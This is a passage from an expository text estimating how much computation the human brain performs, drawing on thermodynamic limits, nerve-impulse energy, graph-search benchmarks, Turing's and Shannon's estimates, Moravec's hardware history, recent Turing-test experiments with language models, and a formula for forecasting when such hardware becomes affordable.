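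Resetting a memory cell to 0 turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The cell's entropy, which measures how many physical states it could be in, therefore falls. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a fall in total entropy, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. The minimum heat for each erased bit is

*kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to

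1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives a limit of 1.6 × 10²² for the same power and temperature, more than twice as high. He puts the minimum energy at 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is the value the formula gives with the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693). The higher limit therefore looks like a slip.

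Uncertainty about the brain's power consumption has little effect on the limit. Most estimates, including McCulloch's from blood flow, lie between 10 and 20 watts. Upkeep, such as making proteins, takes 25 to 40 percent of the energy. Using the lowest power and the highest share for upkeep would reduce the limit by only about a factor of three.

### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An ordinary computer erases information whenever it does arithmetic. If it replaces 58 and 23 with their sum, 81, the result doesn't show which two numbers it added. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit number loses at least 8 bits, so 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second allow about 9 × 10²⁰ such operations a second. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient digital multiplier design erases 512 bits to multiply two 8-bit numbers, which lowers the limit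 to about 10¹⁹ operations a second.

These limits apply to a conventional computer on the brain's power budget. They would apply to the brain only if it erased about as many bits for the same work, which in principle it doesn't have to do. Factoring 221 into 13 and 17 can take many operations, but it doesn't have to erase anything, because the number and its pair of prime factors determine each other. Any other computation can also avoid erasure by keeping enough information to recover its inputs. For example, a machine that adds 58 and 23 can recover the 58 if it keeps the 23 alongside the sum, 81. After copying the final answer, the machine can run the calculation backward to clear its working memory. This takes fairly little extra time and memory, so a reversible computer could exceed 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on 20 watts.

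Carlsmith asked physicists whether the brain might compute reversibly. Jess Riedel doubted it because much of the brain's job is to discard information. Someone dodging a rock, for example, has to reduce trillions of photons to a choice between left and right. Jared Kaplan expected computing systems in general to erase about one bit per operation. Paul Christiano replied that if evolution had found useful reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, also thought some of the brain's processes might be close to reversible.

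Carlsmith found the evidence from the brain's hardware more convincing. Reversible computing needs extremely precise components that waste almost no energy, whereas neurons are large, warm and noisy, and depend on chemicals diffusing through fluid. A single impulse in the cortex dissipates more than ten billion times Landauer's limit. Even one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, releases about 36 times that limit. Twenty watts corresponds to about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second, and Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP. That would limit the brain to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

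Carlsmith therefore considers it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but he doesn't treat the limit as proven. The hardware argument depends on how wasteful neurons are, not on Landauer's principle, and it assumes that researchers haven't overlooked a highly efficient process. Such processes do exist in biology; by one estimate, cells build proteins using only about ten times the minimum energy.

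The limit also does not constrain the computation needed to simulate the brain's chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gives 10²⁵ FLOP/s or more for detailed emulations, which is compatible with the limit because a simulation may calculate a great deal that does not contribute to the brain's performance. Of the estimates for performing the brain's tasks, the one based on Beniaguev's network, 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, comes closest to the limit. It would be within the limit if each FLOP corresponded to one erased bit, but would exceed it if each corresponded to eight.

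### Merkle's estimate from the cost of an impulse

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) used the energy that a nerve impulse actually consumes. Many axons have an insulating sheath with a small gap about every millimeter, and impulses jump from gap to gap. Each jump discharges the membrane, which the cell then has to recharge like a capacitor. For a small axon, Merkle estimated a capacitance *C* of 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and an effective voltage *V* of 0.11 volts, so a jump costs

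½*CV*² = ½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

Merkle estimated that the brain uses 25 watts and rounded this down to 10, since much of that energy does not go to useful computing. Ten watts is enough for nerve impulses to make 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. Together, the impulses could travel two billion kilometers every second.

To convert jumps into synaptic operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. People can recognize a picture in about 100 milliseconds, and crossing a synapse takes about one millisecond, so a signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. Merkle assumed that it crosses all 100 over a path of about 100 millimeters. This gives one synapse per millimeter and 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second.

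This is the weakest step. If a signal crossed only ten synapses on the same path, the total would be ten times smaller. The total could also be too low, because an axon branches and reaches many synapses at once, which a count along a single path leaves out.

Merkle's figure estimates the brain's actual activity, while Landauer's limit gives only an upper bound. Similarly, dividing a bus company's fuel by what its buses burn per kilometer gives a reasonable estimate of how far they drove. Dividing it by the least energy that physics allows for moving a bus gives only a maximum, which could be a million times the actual distance. Merkle divided the brain's energy use by the energy its own mechanism needs for an impulse, so his result should be close to the truth if he got that second number right and the energy really goes to impulses.

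Later figures suggest that most of the brain's energy does not go to impulses and synaptic events. Sandberg cites Peter Lennie's finding that impulses take about 13 percent of it, and transmitter release and related processes about 1 percent. Sandberg also reports a calculation by Karlheinz Meier that assigns 10⁻¹⁰ joules to an impulse and 10⁻¹⁴ to each synapse it activates. At 10¹¹ impulses and 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second, impulses and synaptic events use 10 watts each, which accounts for the brain's full 20 watts. Scaling Meier's calculation down to 14 percent of that power gives only 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second. This is within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ and about a fourteenth of Merkle's total. Merkle expected his figure to be somewhat high and thought the error unlikely to exceed a factor of ten.

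Merkle combined this result with a synapse count and a retina estimate, and concluded that the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. In an online discussion that June, Thomas Donaldson dismissed a possible error of a factor of ten as trivial and asked what the number meant. Merkle (1989) replied that hardware would soon outperform the brain by a large margin, and imagined a desktop computer that performs 10²⁵ gate operations a second and would have the abilities of a billion to a trillion people once someone wrote the software. Those numbers of people come from dividing 10²⁵ by the two ends of Merkle's range, which treats one gate operation as equivalent to one synaptic operation. Adding two 8-bit numbers takes about 40 gate operations, so the comparison overstates the computer's capacity even if the software exists.

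### How efficient is the brain?

In 1998, Simon Laughlin and colleagues measured how much energy blowflies' eyes use per bit of information, using fluctuations in brightness to deliver known amounts of information to the light receptors. Collell and Fauquet (2015), in *Brain activity and cognition*, report a figure of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, or 17 million times Landauer's minimum. They equate this with the energy from 10,000 molecules of ATP, but that many molecules release only about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, a fiftieth as much. Carlsmith quotes a range from Laughlin's study, 10⁵ to 10⁸ *kT* per bit, that includes both figures. Whichever is right, the fly's cells use at least 100,000 times the minimum.

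The table shows how many of each event 20 watts could pay for if all the power went to that event.

| Event | Joules | Number per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at Landauer's limit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Splitting one ATP molecule | 10⁻¹⁹ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Sending an impulse 1 millimeter (Merkle) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Passing on one bit in a blowfly's eye | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
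| One FLOP on a V100 chip | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10¹² |
| One impulse (Meier), without its synapses | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹¹ |

Any estimate of the brain's efficiency depends on what counts as useful work. Sandberg cites a simple network model in which each impulse destroys about one bit of information about the network's earlier state. At 10¹¹ impulses a second, the minimum power would be less than a billionth of a watt, about 11 orders of magnitude below what the brain uses. Sandberg also considers the case where each synapse does as much work as a program running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, about 1.2 million FLOP/s. Synapses would then operate within a factor of about 17 of Landauer's limit, or about 7 with the corrected minimum. Sandberg calls them fairly efficient on this basis, which assumes that everything in the simulation is useful work.

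Comparisons with computers have the same problem. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer equal to the human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, a trillion times his figure for the brain. Using the average energy use of the world's computers, Sandberg calculated that Krauss's figure implies about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, ten V100 chips could provide that computing while drawing 3 kilowatts, or 150 times the brain's power. Krauss's gap therefore comes largely from a high estimate of how much computing the brain does.

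Jacob Cannell argues in the essay *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is efficient. Cannell points out that a switch operating at Landauer's minimum is useless, since it either fails half the time or takes forever. A reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), and a less reliable one about a tenth of that. Cannell then assumes that a signal uses this much energy for every nanometer of wire. A millimeter contains a million nanometers, so sending one bit that far takes 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ joules. At 10 bits a second, the brain's wiring would need 0.1 to 1 watt.

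Cannell separately estimates the minimum power the synapses need. An analog device needs about 100,000 charge carriers to multiply with 8-bit precision, because with fewer, random variation swamps the result. At 0.1 electronvolts per carrier, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second need about another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, so Cannell concludes that, for its size, it is within about a factor of ten of the limit.

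*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that these are engineering constraints rather than laws of thermodynamics. Superconducting wires, for example, can already carry signals at liquid nitrogen temperature, although Cannell dismisses them as impractical. An argument that no future inventor could beat the brain needs a limit that no invention can avoid.

The objection is right about what the argument proves. Cannell's minimum also fits poorly with Merkle's figure for a real axon, 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per millimeter, which is below even the figure for the lower-energy wire that Cannell considers possible. Merkle's figure may be several times too low, so the mismatch is not decisive, but it suggests that Cannell's energy per nanometer is not a firm minimum. Cannell's argument does explain how neurons can use millions of times more energy than Landauer's minimum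 without being badly made. They send signals over long distances through warm, wet wires, and Landauer's minimum does not include the energy needed to do that.

Even a brain with perfectly efficient hardware could use inefficient methods. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. People have to use slow, general-purpose thinking to sort the list, although a circuit of neurons built for sorting could presumably be much faster. We therefore cannot infer how much computing a task needs from the energy a neuron uses.

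### Traversed edges per second

Large computers often spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. To measure how well a computer moves data, engineers use a test in which a program searches a huge random graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The program starts at one node, visits all its neighbors, then their neighbors, and so on. The score is the number of traversed edges per second (TEPS).

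AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, from 2015, applies this measure to the brain by treating neurons as nodes and synapses as edges. Each impulse that crosses a synapse counts as one traversed edge, so with AI Impacts' figures,

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 impulses per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

The best supercomputer at the time, Sequoia, managed 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, which is inside the range but near the bottom.

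To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared eight supercomputers and found that they averaged 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. This is about 590 FLOPs per edge. If the brain had the same ratio, its lower figure would convert to

1.8 × 10¹³ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOP/s,

and its upper figure to about 4 × 10¹⁷. The published range is slightly lower, from 0.9 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷, because the calculation uses the median ratio, 1.9, instead of the mean.

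AI Impacts presents TEPS as a fairly independent complement to estimates of computing. The conversion uses new evidence, but the TEPS figure is a count of synaptic events, the same quantity that counting estimates use. AI Impacts' results are higher than Carlsmith's mainly because it counts 590 FLOPs per event, while Carlsmith counts 1 to 100.

The benchmark is also only a rough match for the brain. Its nodes have 32 edges on average, while AI Impacts estimates 3,600 to 6,400 connections per neuron. AI Impacts expects this to make little difference, because search time depends mostly on the total number of edges. The brain's connections are probably more local than a random graph's, which should make its traffic easier for a computer to handle. The count also leaves out communication inside neurons, and an impulse may carry more information than a visit to a node.

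### Do brains and supercomputers share a ratio?

We can use newer machines to check the ratio between search speed and arithmetic speed, which should at least be stable among computers if it is informative about brains. The table takes search speeds from Graph500, the ranking for the search test, and arithmetic speeds from the HPCG Benchmark list, then applies each machine's ratio to the brain.

| Machine | TEPS | FLOP/s | FLOPs per edge | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
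|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of AI Impacts' eight | – | – | 590 | 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Fugaku | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2,200 | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Aurora | 6.9 × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 15,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Frontier | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 46,000 | 8 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁹ |

The ratio varies greatly between machines. Frontier performs nearly 80 times as many FLOPs per edge as the machines in the original comparison, so basing the estimate for the brain on Frontier would make it nearly 80 times higher. Part of the difference may come from software, because Aurora and Frontier have graphics chips but ran search programs adapted from those of Fugaku, which has none. But the three machines were also built for different mixes of work, and we can't infer from their designs or from AI Impacts' eight examples which mix the brain evolved to handle.

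The TEPS comparison is more useful without the conversion. Fugaku's 2 × 10¹⁴ TEPS is well within the brain's range, so on this measure at least one existing computer can move signals about as fast as a brain.

### Comparing the brain with one chip

Christiano suggested another way to infer the brain's computing from its communication. If a chip and a brain communicate about equally well, one might guess that they also compute about equally well. Carlsmith compares this reasoning to judging two cooks when all you know is that their cheesecake crusts are equally good. Your best guess is that their fillings are equally good too.

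By Christiano's estimate, the V100 has a 300-fold lead over the brain in long-distance communication. Its lead over short distances is only about tenfold, since the chip moves 10¹² bytes a second to and from its memory, while nearby neurons exchange about 10¹¹ bytes a second if each impulse carries 10 bits. On this argument, the brain's computing capacity is probably no greater than the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

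Comparing memory instead of communication gives an estimate thousands of times higher. If each synapse stores about a byte, it would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s to match the brain's synaptic storage, and together those chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

A better version of the argument would be based on how evolution should have divided energy and space between computing and communication. A brain that did the equivalent of 10²⁰ FLOP/s but moved data as slowly as Christiano estimates might have worked better with fewer resources for computing and more for wiring. That would be evidence against very high estimates, but making this argument requires knowing how much computing and communication each help with the tasks brains perform. The best balance differs between tasks and has changed over time even in computers. Carlsmith gives the method little weight.

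## Estimating what a machine needs for a given task

An estimate can also start from a task instead of the brain. The author picks something people do, imagines how a machine might do it, and works out the storage and speed that method needs. This avoids deciding what a synapse computes, but the quality of the imagined method limits the accuracy of the estimate.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) uses conversation as the task. In its imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man who pretends to be a woman and a woman who tries to help the interrogator tell them apart. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong just as often if a machine took the man's place. Because the messages are typed, the machine can win without a human-like voice, face, or body.

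In 1950, Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), later authors often treat about 70 percent as the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing meant the figure only as a prediction about machines around the year 2000.

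### Turing's budget for the imitation game

Any digital computer can imitate any other machine that moves between definite states if it has enough storage, enough speed and the right program. Turing therefore had to estimate these three requirements.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing noted that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he favored the lower values. He thought that people use only a very small fraction of this capacity for the higher types of thinking, and probably use most of the rest to retain visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play the imitation game, at least against a blind person. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at 2 × 10⁹ bits. The Manchester computer held about 165,000 bits, one six-thousandth of his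 10⁹ figure, but he considered 10⁷ bits practicable with existing techniques.

Turing thought machines probably did not need to be any faster, because the parts that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times as fast as the cells do. This left a margin for inefficiency.

That left the program. Turing wrote about a thousand binary digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

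60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ bits.

The calculation works only if the workers fill the entire store by hand and work every day of the year. At 250 working days a year, they would need 67 years. Turing added the condition that none of their work was thrown away, and said that a faster method seemed desirable.

Turing's alternative was to write a much simpler program that could learn, and then educate it like a child. He hoped that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." Rewards and punishments alone would teach it too slowly, because each conveys at most about one bit. At one reward or punishment per second, delivering 10⁹ bits would take 32 years without a break, so the teacher would also need to give the machine information in some language.

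Turing had reasoned similarly in 1947, in his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*. The ACE, a computer that Britain's National Physical Laboratory was designing, would store about 200,000 bits as pulses of sound in 200 tubes of mercury, each holding 1,024 bits. Turing guessed that this was comparable to the memory of a minnow. He estimated the human brain's memory at about 10¹⁰ bits, 50,000 times as much, but hoped that a few million would be enough for real progress.

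In the lecture, Turing explained why he worried more about storage than speed. The ACE would do a human clerk's calculations in a ten-thousandth of the time. Its memory could hold about 6,400 instructions of 32 bits each, and a multiplication, the slowest kind, would take a little over two milliseconds. If the machine carried out each instruction only once, it would finish a full memory of them in sixteen seconds at most. Turing concluded that speed makes a machine commercially worthwhile, but that storage determines whether it can do more than trivial work.

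Turing's conclusion that programming was the main problem depends on both hardware estimates, and each has a weak step. He had no measurement of the share of the brain used for thinking. If he had taken a tenth of the highest estimate of the brain's capacity instead of a tenth of the lowest, the imitation game would have needed 10¹⁴ bits. Landauer later estimated from memory tests that a person retains about 10⁹ bits in total, which suggests that Turing's store could hold a person's knowledge, though not necessarily the program for using it.

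The speed comparison does not account for the brain's cells all working at once, a point Good later stressed. If the game required all of the brain's more than 10¹⁰ cells, a machine that did one operation at a time, a thousand times as fast as one cell, would be at least 10⁷ times too slow. Turing's argument works only if a program needs to match just a tiny fraction of the brain's activity.

### Counting chess games

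Turing thought a limited field such as chess was a good place to start. He told his 1947 audience that it would probably be quite easy to program the ACE to beat an average player, and that Claude Shannon had already won games by following mechanical rules.

In 1950 Shannon calculated what perfect chess would take. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side can go about 1,000 different ways. A game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which makes

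(10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ possible games.

A machine that checked one possible chess game every microsecond would need about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move. Shannon wrote "over 10⁹⁰ years", which is true but far below this figure. A table listing the best move for every position would avoid the search, but Shannon estimated that there are about 10⁴³ positions, far too many to store.

A practical chess program would have to stop after a few moves and judge the positions it reaches by rules such as counting the pieces. Looking three moves ahead for each side means examining about 10⁹ positions, which would take 17 minutes at one per microsecond. Shannon expected a program that examined every line of play this way to be slow and weak, and he preferred one that followed only the promising lines.

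In 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov with a method closer to the one Shannon had doubted. Moravec reports that it had 256 chess chips and looked ahead an average of fourteen half-moves (one player's turn each). With 30 choices at each turn, a full search to that depth covers 30¹⁴, or about 5 × 10²⁰, positions. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have needed 76,000 years to search them all.

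A method called alpha–beta pruning makes up the difference. Suppose a program has found one move that keeps the game level and is considering another. If the first opposing reply it examines wins the program's queen for nothing, it can reject the move without examining the other 29 replies. When the program happens to examine the best moves first, it reaches the same decision as a full search after examining only about 2 × 30⁷, or 4 × 10¹⁰, positions. At 200 million a second that takes under four minutes, close to the average of about three minutes that tournament players spend on a move. Real programs do not order moves perfectly, and Deep Blue searched some lines deeper than others, but the calculation shows that its depth came more from pruning than from speed. Deep Blue was 200 times as fast as Shannon's imaginary machine, while pruning can reduce the number of positions by a factor of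 10¹⁰ at that depth.

Better programs later reduced the computing needed even further. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Its opponents were weaker than Kasparov, but its results were those of a top grandmaster. Shannon's 10¹²⁰ is still the correct figure for playing perfectly by checking every game, but a program can beat people with imperfect play and far less computing.

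### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec, by contrast, thought computer chess advanced steadily because computer companies lent their best machines for it, while the rest of artificial intelligence stalled for thirty years because it lacked computing power.

His evidence is a history of the computing power researchers could afford. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. In the 1960s, research centers paid a few million dollars for machines that ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Through the 1970s they used PDP-10s, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought 1 MIPS VAX computers for $100,000, and by mid-decade individual researchers had Sun-3 workstations with the same speed for $10,000. By 1990 a personal computer with that speed cost $1,000. As funding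 tightened and the number of researchers grew, the field had used all the progress in hardware to get cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

Then prices could fall no further, and speeds began to rise, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and results followed. Moravec found that 1 MIPS was enough for a robot to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a patch of gray, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Programs that used hand-written rules to read printed text worked well at about 10 MIPS, and ones that learned unfamiliar typefaces appeared above 100. In 1992 the speech recognizer Sphinx II used about 115 MIPS, much of it in special circuits, to understand any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words.

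The timing fits his explanation, but a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one if someone is willing to wait. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for sixty years, after running for five weeks at 50 MIPS. At 1 MIPS it would have taken nearly five years. If speed had been the only obstacle, someone could have had the proof much earlier, but researchers in the 1970s didn't have EQP. Waiting is not an option for a robot driving on a road, because it has to process what it sees in time to steer.

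Many researchers reply that better algorithms produced much of the progress that Moravec credits to hardware. Katja Grace reviewed progress in six areas of computing in 2013, including chess and factoring large numbers, and found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Moravec acknowledged that chess needed "a handful of good ideas", but he gave most of the credit to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. Sphinx II also depended on a learning method and on hundreds of hours of recorded speech, which a faster processor could not have replaced.

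The two explanations are hard to separate because fast machines help people find good algorithms. A researcher who waits five weeks for a result instead of five years can try many more ideas in a career. Moravec's history gives good reason to think that 1 MIPS held the field back, but it does not show that each skill requires a fixed number of MIPS. The phone that played like a grandmaster is evidence that the requirement can fall by a factor of ten thousand.

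### Playing the imitation game

Turing wrote that the only satisfactory support for his prediction would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In most earlier experiments, the interrogator talked to a single partner, either a person or a machine. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* objects that this version is very simple because the interrogator cannot compare the machine with a real person. Jones and Bergen returned to Turing's three-way arrangement.

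The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each interrogator held two typed conversations side by side for up to five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, then had to say which partner was human. The machines waited before sending each message, as if typing it. Some models received only basic instructions and background information. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

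The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. A share of 50 percent means interrogators did no better than guessing.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
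| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than not, and they could not reliably tell Llama from a person. Jones and Bergen (2026) added 396 fifteen-minute games in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Interrogators took Llama for the human in 56 percent of its games and the newer GPT-5 in 59 percent. In a small Finnish-language experiment reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges gave the right final answer in 17 of 36 games.

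Turing's prediction sets a lower threshold, since an interrogator who is right at most 70 percent of the time is fooled in at least 30 percent of games. Both GPT-4.5 and Llama reached this threshold overall even without the persona. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three percentage points of it on Prolific, so reaching it is poor evidence of general ability.

The result also depends on what the interrogators ask. Turing imagined them setting sums and chess problems, but only 12 percent of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning, while 61 percent involved small talk. One of the best reasons for judging a player to be human was that the player did not know something. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave 557 pairs of transcripts from the same study to automated judges. The commercial detector GPTZero picked out the human in 89 percent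 of pairs, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78 percent. The original interrogators had been right in 55 percent of those games. Passing therefore shows that a machine can fool ordinary people in a short chat, but its conversation may still differ detectably from a person's.

### How much storage the winner used

Of the models that passed, only Llama has a published size, 405 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up

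4.05 × 10¹¹ × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹² bits,

or 6,500 times Turing's estimate. The version in the experiment was probably half that size. Jones and Bergen used a copy that the hosting company Together AI offered under the label "Turbo", and according to Together AI's *Llama 3.1* (2024), its Turbo models stored each parameter in 8 bits. That makes about 3.2 × 10¹² bits. NVIDIA has fitted the model onto two graphics chips at 4 bits per parameter, or 1.6 × 10¹² bits, but Jones and Bergen did not test a copy compressed that far.

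These figures show how much storage was enough, but not that Turing's 10⁹ was too low, because nobody designed Llama to play the imitation game in as little space as possible. Llama also holds computer code, several languages and a great deal of specialist knowledge, little of which comes up in five minutes of small talk. Jones and Bergen tried seven language models in a preliminary study and kept the ones that did best, rather than looking for the smallest machine that could pass.

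Their results show that storage was not all that mattered. With the same parameters, Llama won most of its games when given the persona and lost most without it. Turing's 10⁹ bits would hold 62 million parameters at 16 bits each, or 250 million at 4 bits. The main experiments included no language model that small, so they don't show whether one could pass.

Turing's view of programming has held up better. By 2000 an ordinary personal computer's disk drive held well over 10⁹ bits, yet nobody had a program that could use them to pass for a person. If his storage estimate was right, the program was the missing part, as he had said. The eventual solution was also closer to his child machine than to a program written by sixty programmers. People wrote a fairly short learning program, which set the parameters by training on text.

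### The computing in a conversation

Language models write one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one, and 100 tokens make about 75 English words. For each token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter it uses and adds the result to a running total, so it performs about 2 FLOPs per active parameter. ("Active" matters because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.) Llama 3.1 405B uses them all, which gives

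2 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ ≈ 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

This leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the conversation but adds little in a short chat.

Speaking at 160 words a minute takes about 3.5 tokens a second, and customers usually get text faster than that. *Meta Llama 3.1 405B Instruct Turbo*, an advertisement by the reseller ModelsLab, gives a top speed of 80 tokens a second for the version in the experiment.

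| Pace | Tokens per second | Running compute, FLOP/s | Share of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 3.5 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 1/350 |
| Fast serving | 80 | 6.5 × 10¹³ | 1/15 |

Processing input takes the model about as much computation per token as generating output. If the instructions and both sides of a chat came to 2,000 tokens, and the computer processed each one once, a whole game would take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A machine running at Carlsmith's figure for the brain would do that in less than two seconds.

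This is still an enormous amount of arithmetic for a machine of 1950. Turing gave 32 microseconds for an addition on the ACE and a little over 2 milliseconds for a multiplication. At those speeds, the 4 × 10¹¹ multiplications and as many additions needed for one token would take about 26 years. His belief that machines were already fast enough is therefore wrong for this method, but it could be right for another. A program that looked up only the few facts it needed would not have to use all of its memory for every word.

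Whether a computer can run the model also depends on the size and speed of its memory, not only on its FLOP/s. A single V100 graphics chip performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, enough arithmetic for about 120 tokens a second, but its memory is far too small to hold the model. Storing the parameters at 8 bits each takes fourteen V100s. To generate a token for one customer, the chips have to read every parameter from memory. Each chip reads about 10¹² bytes a second, so together they can generate at most 35 tokens a second, which uses only 2 percent of their arithmetic capacity. Companies avoid much of this waste by serving many customers at once, so that each read of the parameters produces a token for every customer.

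### Why the model needs less than the brain estimate

Llama can hold a conversation at speaking speed on about 1/350 of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. One explanation is that a machine needs less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That would not contradict Carlsmith, whose range starts at 10¹³ FLOP/s. Running Llama at 80 tokens a second takes an amount of compute within that range.

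Conversation may use only a small part of the brain, since a person who is chatting also sees the room, sits upright and keeps breathing. If typed conversation took 1 percent of the brain's capacity, that would be 10¹³ FLOP/s, less than four times the model's figure. But nobody knows the right percentage, which is also a problem for scaling-up estimates.

Llama also lacks abilities that an estimate for a brain must include. It takes in only text, controls no body, and does not change its parameters during a conversation, so each new conversation starts with no memory of the last unless someone supplies a record. Speech seems harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners correctly identified 84 percent of the spoken conversations that involved a machine. Moravec had expected social interaction to be among the last skills that machines would master, along with walking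 and hand-eye coordination. A typed chat requires the words of social interaction but not the voice, face or timing, which may be why machines managed it with so much less computing than he predicted for human abilities as a whole.

Counting only visible words can also underestimate the computation a model uses, because many newer models write long chains of hidden reasoning before they answer. A 100-token answer takes about 29 seconds to speak, and in that time a machine at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 2.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A model of Llama's size would use the same amount for that answer if it first wrote about 35,000 hidden tokens.

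People also think before they speak, though, and a fair comparison has to include that time. An hour of silent thought at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, enough for Llama to write 4.4 million tokens. If a person needs an hour to solve a problem and a model needs 100,000 tokens, the model uses about a fortieth of the computing estimated for the brain. If the model needs ten million tokens, it uses more than twice as much as the brain. Which of them uses more computing, and by how much, therefore depends on the problem.

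## From a capacity estimate to a date

To turn a brain estimate into a date, forecasters asked when a given sum of money would buy that much computing. If computing per dollar doubles at a steady rate, the answer is

year = present year + doubling time × log₂(computing needed ÷ computing available).

In 1998, for example, individual AI programs ran at about 500 MIPS, according to Moravec, and he estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS. That is a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. Programs would reach that speed in 2016 if it doubled every year, in 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2033 if it doubled every two years.

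### Five forecasts of brain-sized hardware
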